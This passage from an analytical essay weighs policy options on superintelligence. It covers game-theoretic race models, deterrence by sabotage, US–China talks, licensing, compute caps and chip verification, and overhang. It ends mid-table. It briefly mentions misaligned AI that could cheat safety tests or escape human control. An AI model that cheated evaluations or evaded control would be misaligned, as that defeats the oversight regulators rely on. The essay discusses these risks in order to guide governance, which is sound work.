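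Below a risk of about 2.4%, both states prefer a race to mutual restraint. Between about 2.4% and 9.1%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by building whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. Above 9.1%, building alone is worse than leaving things as they are, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, because a state whose rival is racing still does better to race.

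A planner who ran both states and added up their scores would build only if the risk were below 2.4%. Between 2.4% and 9.1%, each state would build even though the planner wouldn't. The median researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey falls in this range.

When the risk is above 9.1%, the higher it is, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. At a 10% risk, a state should hold back only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will too. At 20% it needs to be only 33% sure, and at 50% only 8%.

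If a state expects its rival to race, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, because holding back wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. At a 20% risk, racing scores −180 and holding back scores −240, and the 60-point gap comes entirely from winning or losing the race.

Entailed losses work in the same way. Suppose each state would lose self-government worth 30 even if superintelligence succeeded, whoever built it. With no risk of catastrophe, a race now leaves each state with an expected payoff of −5, so both would prefer that nobody built it. Each would still build, because a lone builder gains 70 and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses 80. The prisoner's dilemma now holds at every risk of catastrophe up to about 6.5%.

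### What the formal models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a contest in which each team chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety means slower progress. Teams are most tempted to neglect safety when they are almost level. Knowing too much about a rival's progress also raises the danger, perhaps because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows how much caution it must give up to get ahead. A catastrophe is more likely with more teams and less likely with a smaller prize for winning. In the model, a catastrophe is never worse for a team than complete defeat by a rival, which is a serious limitation if the catastrophe is extinction.

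Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025 that he revised in May 2026, allows the catastrophe to be as bad as one likes. He finds that it doesn't stop the race. In his model, a state either launches first or lets its rival do so. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is aligned, D the loss each state suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of building the system. A state prefers leading to following when V is above I/π. D doesn't affect this choice because a state suffers the same loss whether it leads or follows. But the leader expects to gain from a launch only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states race even though each expects to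 lose by it.

Suppose the system costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. States will then race for any prize above 12.5, although launching makes sense on its own merits only for a prize above 262.5. If a catastrophe would cost 2,000, the 262.5 threshold rises to 512.5 and the 12.5 threshold doesn't change. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states race against their own interests. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. There, the prospect of a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to hold back.

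The incentive to race grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. A state that gives its own system an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70% believes that going first would cut the risk by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 100, ten times the cost of building, so the state would launch even if there were no prize. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as having justified racing this way. He therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster that humanity survives, would end the race, since it could convince each side that it must be the one in control.

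Tan would change the payoffs instead. A regulator could make developers put down a large deposit that they lose if they launch without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, that share would have to be about 49% for the states to hold out for as large a prize as a planner acting for both would.

The model's weakness is that every state must either launch or be beaten, which leaves out the possibility that nobody launches. Tan defends this by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side can assume the other is speeding up. He contrasts his work with a RAND Corporation study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which looks at states that haven't started racing. That study finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving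 first. The two results are compatible, and which applies depends on whether a rival might still hold back. Tan places the United States and China inside the suicide region, but he infers this from their behaviour and doesn't estimate the size of the prize or the catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium. In their model, a state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is slower but perfectly safe. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. If the loser gets nothing and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

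| Cost of a catastrophe | Evenly matched states | One state has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear lead can therefore help or hurt. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, a leader that pauses invites its rival to overtake. At five times as bad, the rival also has too much to fear, so both pause without having to trust each other. In the invented game, the ratio is about 6.3. At a 15% risk, evenly matched states in either model can settle on restraint or on a race.

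The thresholds depend on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as Roussel and colleagues assume, evenly matched states can sustain a pause when a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. At a 5% risk, the figure would be about 2.9. The 15% is a rough reading of several surveys, which is defensible, but a government could easily choose a lower number.

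A more important assumption in the paper's equations is that when two states both pause, one still wins and gets the full prize at no risk. This is a slower and completely safe race, so it makes restraint look like less of a sacrifice than a ban would be. The result supports slowing development better than it supports giving up superintelligence. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

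### Whether someone will build it anyway

Even if somebody will build superintelligence eventually, one state's restraint can change when it is built and make it more or less dangerous. People often overlook this when they argue that restraint only changes who builds it. Suppose the leading state stopped, and its rival took three years to reach the same point. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would be about 15% when the rival launched. The rival might also take longer without the leader's research and models to copy. But it might be more careless, and if that made its launch twice as dangerous, the leader's restraint would have raised the risk to about 29%.

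The claim also treats the rival's decision as fixed. Suppose instead that, in the invented game, the rival will certainly race if the first state races, but might hold back if the first state holds back. The first state should then hold back if the chance that its rival builds anyway is below 27% at a 5% risk of catastrophe, 53% at a 10% risk, or 75% at a 20% risk. At a 20% risk, "they will probably build it anyway" is a strong enough reason to race only if "probably" means a chance of more than 75%.

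Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no state is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. A government that sees its opponent racing may conclude that mutual restraint was never possible, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. They also deny that a race was happening in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many advanced models for anyone to download. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI.

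Some evidence counts against them. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan, not a national programme, but it shows that others would still be pursuing superintelligence if America halted. American officials have also begun talking openly about a race. The claim of inevitability therefore describes the American government better than it did in 2025, but it remains unproven for the Chinese government.

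The argument from rivals is also stronger over fifty years than over five. Today's most advanced systems need huge data centres, which few organisations can build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to remove that need eventually, which would increase the number of possible builders. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to explain how it would hold once that happened, but someone who wants a ten-year delay may not have to.

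### The case for racing, and the reply

The main argument for racing is that the first country to control AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world would be at stake. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. If the alternative is permanent domination by a dictatorship, a considerable risk of catastrophe might be worth taking.

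Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention several reasons to reach AGI quickly. It would bring benefits sooner and boost safety research, as Bostrom also expects. Speed could also matter if AI systems start to improve themselves, because a lead of a few months could then become overwhelming and a country that falls slightly behind might never catch up.

In reply to the main argument, they doubt that a small lead would be enough. An AI thirty steps ahead of today's might defeat an opponent still at step fifteen, but perhaps not one at step twenty-nine. Keeping a large lead is difficult because catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, and because states can steal models. By the estimates they cite, AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the best-equipped governments. A desperate rival might also attack the leader's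 data centres.

Self-improving AI could overcome these obstacles by letting the leader advance faster than rivals could copy. But it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its system, and a state that can't control its AI can't use it to dominate others. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

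These doubts could make restraint much easier. If winning the invented game were worth only 40 and the penalty for being beaten were only 10, mutual restraint would be stable at any risk above 3.8%, rather than 9.1%. The median researcher's estimate of 5% would then be above the threshold.

Safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems, but they need time to act on what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe only while their systems' capabilities remain below the level they know how to handle. Testing can show them that they are about to cross that level, but this is useless if they can't stop. And if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI is available for half as long before a more capable one replaces it. A race would bring AGI as quickly as Bostrom recommends, but would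 make it very hard to pause before launch, which he also recommends.

Aligned AI would also leave several dangers in place. A government could use an obedient system to seize power, or start a war to stop its rival from getting one. People could gradually hand over their institutions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Preventing these dangers takes laws and negotiations, which don't speed up when AI research does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are particularly worried about nuclear war. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines and missiles, each side would have more reason to fear a disarming first strike, and a race would leave diplomats less time to reduce tensions.

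They summarise the argument in a table of payoffs. At first, racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and being left behind 0. They reduce the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is true only in the narrow sense that racing and restraint now score the same if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing still scores higher. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, which is plausible but much harder to establish than the dangers of racing.

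### Threatening sabotage

A state could threaten to stop its rival instead of racing or trusting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a state that tried to build superintelligence on its own could expect others to disrupt the project, covertly at first and by military force as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try to build it.

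In the invented game, building alone at a 5% risk is worth 45, which is why restraint fails. Suppose a rival might shut the project down, which would prevent any catastrophe but leave the builder at −50. Building alone then stops being worthwhile once the chance of a shutdown exceeds about 47%. But the rival also has to be willing to act. It would lose 97.5 if it were beaten, so even an attack that was certain to work would be rational only if the chance of starting a war in which the rival lost 1,000 was below about 10%. A threat to attack therefore isn't believable if the attack would probably start such a war.

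This is one of the main doubts that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise. As developers improve their defences, covert methods may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might also attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its opponent was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence works only if all important governments believe that crossing the same line would provoke an attack, and that line keeps moving as the technology changes. States might respond by building AI systems designed to overpower their opponents, which would be especially dangerous if those systems were misaligned.

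A race could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which path is more dangerous. They think deterrence could provide more time if a catastrophe or a rival's breakthrough seemed close. Deterrence would probably not last, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving, so it is more useful to people who want to slow superintelligence than to those who want to give it up.

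### What the United States and China are doing

Governments act on their own view of the payoffs, and US President Donald Trump has described his in terms similar to Aschenbrenner's. He told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

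The US lead depends partly on computer chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US government tightened its chip restrictions in mid-November, including on chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it develops its own, which he thought were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the United States could slow down considerably and still be first.

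During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, though the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it an AI dialogue. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

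After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

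If the two countries kept this promise, it could lower the risk of an accidental war, including the kind of nuclear escalation that worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. But the promise covers how armies use AI, so either country could keep it and still launch a superintelligence. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

Military contacts have grown too. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes talks in November on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in early December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China, though he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

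Such contacts could build some of the trust that mutual restraint requires. An agreement to limit superintelligence itself would require much more trust, as well as ways to check that both sides complied. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but he has also said he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and he calls the technology "almost completely good". In the invented game, trust helps only when leaders think the risk is high enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a president who put it at 1% would want to race even against a rival he trusted completely.

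## Choosing between speeding up, slowing down and restricting

A government that wants superintelligence sooner, later or never needs a way to bring that about. To delay superintelligence, for example, it could rely on one careful company to hold back, make every company apply for a licence, or agree a common pace with China. These methods protect different things, and some could leave people worse off than doing nothing.

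### Speeding up

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die for lack of it was a form of murder. A less heated case for speeding up uses an analogy from Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted in an essay on the website Human Progress, replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones. For example, a civilisation that can make a vaccine in days has less to fear from an engineered virus.

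Deutsch is right about most inventions, but his argument weakens as the invention gets more dangerous. Suppose a discovery carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation and halves a 0.1% yearly risk from everything else. The lower yearly risk makes up for the initial danger after about 20 years. If the initial danger is 20%, that takes nearly 450 years. Human Progress also mentions asteroids and the expansion of the sun, which are poor reasons to hurry. Mammal species typically last around a million years, so a decade's delay adds very little risk from natural dangers of that kind.

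The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* relies on resilience instead. Rich and technically capable societies can fix problems as they appear, so they don't need to foresee them all. This has worked well for bridges and aircraft, but it requires that people survive an error to learn from it. The article endorses Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposals for building AI quickly in the United States, including joint projects between government and laboratories and faster approval for power stations. The proposals also include a nonproliferation regime, so even this programme for speed would restrict AI in countries outside the coalition.

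Speeding up is the best choice if a launch is already fairly safe, or if developers can make it safe only by building more capable systems. It does most for the old and the ill. But it leaves workers and parliaments less time to adapt, and it fails badly if developers rush to AGI and then can't stop before launching it.

### Speeding up only the defences

Defensive acceleration means speeding up only the technologies that protect people. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wants faster progress on things like air filtering, vaccines and software that is hard to hack. A country can start on this alone, because air filters work whatever its rivals do.

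But an AI that finds flaws in software for the software's owners can also find them for criminals. Defences are also slow to spread. A country might take decades to put air filters in all its schools and offices, while an attacker needs only one working virus. Vaccines and filters save lives, but they don't protect surgeons' jobs or voters' influence, and a superintelligence could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed.

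Buterin accepts that the defences may not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Slowing down

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer stops when it could build AGI and uses its lead to work on safety until a competitor catches up. This needs no regulator, and competition prevents the pause from becoming permanent. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But Bostrom finds it unclear which company is ahead, and he estimates the lead at a few months. A three-month pause would lower a 20% risk to 19.5% if safety improved by 10% a year, or to 14.8% at the 70% annual rate he imagines for the first months after AGI. The pause would therefore reduce risk much only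 if researchers learned a great deal from the real system very quickly.

A company also has to gain a lead before it can use one. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore also encouraging others to race to superintelligence. But Amodei also thinks a company in second place can set an example, so the strategy doesn't strictly require Anthropic to lead.

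A licensing law would make every company in a country meet a safety standard before going further. Amodei's November essay outlines much of such a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the model for dangers such as help with biological attacks and loss of control, and the regulator could forbid its release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

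Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, and each generation does most of the work on the next. With a 90-day wait each time, four generations would take about three years instead of two. The true delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. That would add about two months over the same four generations.

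Bostrom thinks that permitting AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than banning it, because each system would be delayed only for as long as it was unsafe. In practice, he expects regulators to struggle to write precise criteria. They would also need tests that a misaligned system couldn't cheat, and the will to reject a product worth billions. Licensing protects lives better than it protects work, since a machine surgeon that passed every test would be licensed even if it replaced human surgeons.

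A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals, so Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have when they work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators could then check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He expects this to need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

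Amodei wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, without stopping training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to prevent dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason not to have used up the whole delay in 2023. But researchers will be able to learn even more from next year's models, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting a little longer before slowing down.

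*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by AI lab employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), says the world lacks these tools today. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination rather than to slow down now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, as Willison notes. Supporters of a global ban could sign it too, since a ban would need the same inspectors and much of the same equipment.

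Coordinated pacing suits people who think a year or two would make a real difference and that rivals would slow down if they could check on each other. It gives workers and institutions more time to adjust, but it only delays any loss that superintelligence entails. It could fail if companies slowed public releases but not research, because the most dangerous systems would still exist inside the companies. Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

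A slowdown could also fail because China sees it as a trick. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it can't pull ahead during a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei may be right that democracies should keep their lead, but it is hard to ask China for restraint while trying to keep it behind.

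### Restricting some systems and keeping others

People who fear the losses that even a well-behaved superintelligence would bring may want to ban some systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes barring AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under guaranteed human control. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an "oracle" that answers any question but takes no action is general but not autonomous.

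As a backstop, he proposes capping all the computation that goes into a model at 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the computation used to run it at 10^20 FLOP a second. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip common in 2025, performs roughly 10^20 operations a second and would reach the first cap in about four months at full speed.

These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence but would leave room for AGI. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so the speed cap would allow a thousand such simulations. Aguirre therefore adds strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Developers would pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably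 controllable. Liability can't deter a company from a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, and Aguirre relies on licensing for the largest risks. At the top licensing level, developers would have to give numerical safety guarantees before building.

Aguirre's plan protects self-government better than it protects useful human work, because it allows narrow tools, and a superhuman machine surgeon would count as one. He thinks tools could provide most of what people want from AI, though he admits that curing all diseases would take longer. He also claims that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards of superintelligence if humanity waited until it was safe, but that is true only if the wait is short. At present rates, about 620 million people would die in ten years.

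AI built as a tool may not remain one, either. Aguirre concedes that increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. An oracle that can plan a company's year may need only a short program to start carrying out the plan.

The Future of Life Institute published its "Statement on Superintelligence" in October 2025, and AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. These two conditions address Häggström's worries about risk and consent. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met, or how the prohibition would be enforced. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign.

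States may already have a legal duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this duty follows from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact limits. Even if states do have a duty to regulate, they could meet it with licences rather than a ban, and a dying person could invoke their own right to life against a long delay.

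Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw the development of superintelligence everywhere. In a 2023 article that Human Progress quotes, Yudkowsky asked governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for AI, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In November 2025, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce limits. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

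Force on this scale makes sense only if the alternative is extremely dangerous. Suppose an airstrike would certainly prevent a launch but had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity, for an expected loss of 5% of the world's people. If only expected deaths matter, someone who thinks the launch would almost certainly kill everyone should accept the strike, while someone who puts that risk at 3% should not. The proposal protects nearly everything on the list of valued goods if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but it could cause a needless war if they are wrong.

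### Restricting is different from giving up

None of these restrictions would rule out superintelligence permanently. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build it, or even to let machines run the world. The institute's draft agreement is meant to prevent its "premature" creation. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetic engineering to produce a team of geniuses who could help humanity build it safely.

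US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. A permanent ban is the natural choice for someone who thinks superintelligence would destroy something irreplaceable, such as human self-government. But it would also deny the medical benefits of superintelligence to this and every later generation, and leave humanity to face other dangers without it.

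Permanent and temporary bans may differ less in practice, because a later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, and a temporary one will last forever if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it.

### Checking that everyone complies

A cap on computation is easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, because the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and track them to data centres.

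The chips could also carry locks like those in modern phones. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key to sign messages. To locate a chip, an inspector would send it a message and time the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Manufacturers could limit which other chips each chip can connect to, to cap the size of a cluster. Chips could also switch off after a set number of operations unless a regulator renewed their permission, and they could sign a record of the code, data and computation behind a model.

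Countries might fear that whoever held the keys would switch off only their chips. Aguirre suggests that several authorities could share control. Buterin's version would require weekly signatures from three international bodies, and each set of signatures would unlock either every chip in the world or none.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. That may be enough to stop a company from cheating, but a government could defeat the locks by taking chips apart in a laboratory, or make its own chips without locks. Export controls make this problem worse in the long run because they encourage China to build a supply chain that nobody else can inspect.

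Technical progress would weaken the caps even if everyone obeyed them. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most advanced systems followed the same trend, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in five years. At that level, he would only require companies to report. Computing performance has also been getting about 30% cheaper each year. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years and $3,000 in ten.

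Nobody knows whether image recognition is a good guide to superintelligence, so the $3,000 figure is only a warning. Governments could lower the caps over time, as Aguirre suggests, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. To slow the erosion of the caps, the institute's draft would ban the research that causes it. Inspectors would find such research much harder to check than a data centre, since a researcher can improve an algorithm with a notebook and a modest computer. Caps can therefore delay superintelligence by years much more reliably than by decades.

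### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none occurs, people may stop listening to them. And a pause that politicians present as brief may become permanent. Governments could reduce these dangers by tying a pause to particular capabilities and giving it an expiry date, though a known date would let companies wait for it to expire. Campaigners can also state a probability, because a warning of a 20% risk is not refuted if nothing happens.

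Other failures arise when a pause doesn't cover everybody. Work may move underground or to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, where there is less public oversight and perhaps less skill at alignment, and where a small group could use AI to seize power. Campaigning for a pause could alert governments to AI's strategic value, or an agreement could break down in cheating and accusations. These are serious objections to a moratorium in one country, but weaker ones to an agreement with inspectors. The concern about alerting governments is also weaker now, since they already know that AI matters.

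In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", the researcher Katja Grace argued that people give up on coordination too easily, since foreign researchers and officials don't want to die either and may be open to persuasion. She also pointed out that people have held back from many valuable technologies. These examples are a good reply to the claim that restraint is impossible, though few of those technologies were expected to bring as much power as superintelligence.

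Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight over what they have. It would prolong people's exposure to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. Enforcing it might require controls that lead towards totalitarianism. The economic harm might be modest if people could keep using existing systems. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. Inspecting a few hundred data centres needn't threaten anyone's freedom, but the fear of totalitarianism becomes much more reasonable once inspectors have to search homes and offices for small clusters.

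The remaining political dangers are that governments pass useless rules and companies comply on paper without reducing risk, that some campaigners turn violent, and that the industry unites against its critics and sidelines its safety researchers. On regulation, Grace argues that obstructing a technology takes less skill than steering it, so even clumsy rules could give people more time. This is only partly convincing, because clumsy rules might obstruct hospitals' software and leave the most dangerous research alone. On the industry's reaction, she argues that caution is in AI researchers' own interests. Many of them seem to agree, judging by how many signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

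Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and some are unlikely to occur together. A pause too weak to stop secret projects, for instance, is unlikely to produce a tyranny. He also accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, such as attracting money to safety research as a milder alternative. His list shows how much the dangers depend on the kind of pause. He thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for technical reasons than if a mass movement has made superintelligence taboo. A global ban with strict inspections might avoid a secret military race but would be the most likely to become permanent. If the United States and China were about equally advanced, he suggests, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

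### The overhang argument

Bostrom's most technical worry is an overhang, a stock of hardware and algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. A training run's results depend on how much computation it uses and how efficient its algorithms are. Under a ban on large runs, factories can still make chips and researchers can still test ideas on small computers.

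Suppose a developer's supply of chips doubles every year while algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so the effective size of its largest training run grows fivefold a year. If a five-year pause leaves both trends untouched, the first training run afterwards could be 3,125 times as large as the last one before it. People would face that increase all at once, instead of in five steps that each gave them a chance to study the new system, repair what it broke and change the law. Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it.

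Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner might make the transition slower and safer because there would be less spare computing power. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Building AGI sooner reduces spare computing power only if developers don't also increase the supply of chips.

One reply is that the jump takes developers no further than they would have got by the same date without a pause. The pause is worse only if people would have learned more from five years with steadily improving systems than from five years of preparation without them. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that they might have. Someone who thinks safety needs new theory, or that institutions mainly need time, could reasonably disagree.

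The jump would also be smaller if the pause slowed the growth of hardware and algorithms. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't legally use for large training runs, and some improvements in algorithms come from experiments on large systems. If chip supply grew by 20% a year during the pause and algorithms improved by 25% a year, the increase after five years would be about eightfold instead of 3,125-fold. Governments could also raise the cap in stages, for example by a factor of five each year, though they would have to enforce it when the temptation to break it was strongest. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that covers only large training runs and ends overnight, but a much weaker objection to broader restrictions that are lifted gradually.

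### Which beliefs favour which option

A government could combine several of these options, for example by subsidising vaccines, licensing its own companies and negotiating a cap with China. Two people who agree about the risk may prefer different policies if only one of them thinks rivals will cooperate. The table lists the beliefs that make each option most attractive.

| Option | What would be lost | Risk of launching now | Safety progress | Rivals |
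|---|---|---|---|---|
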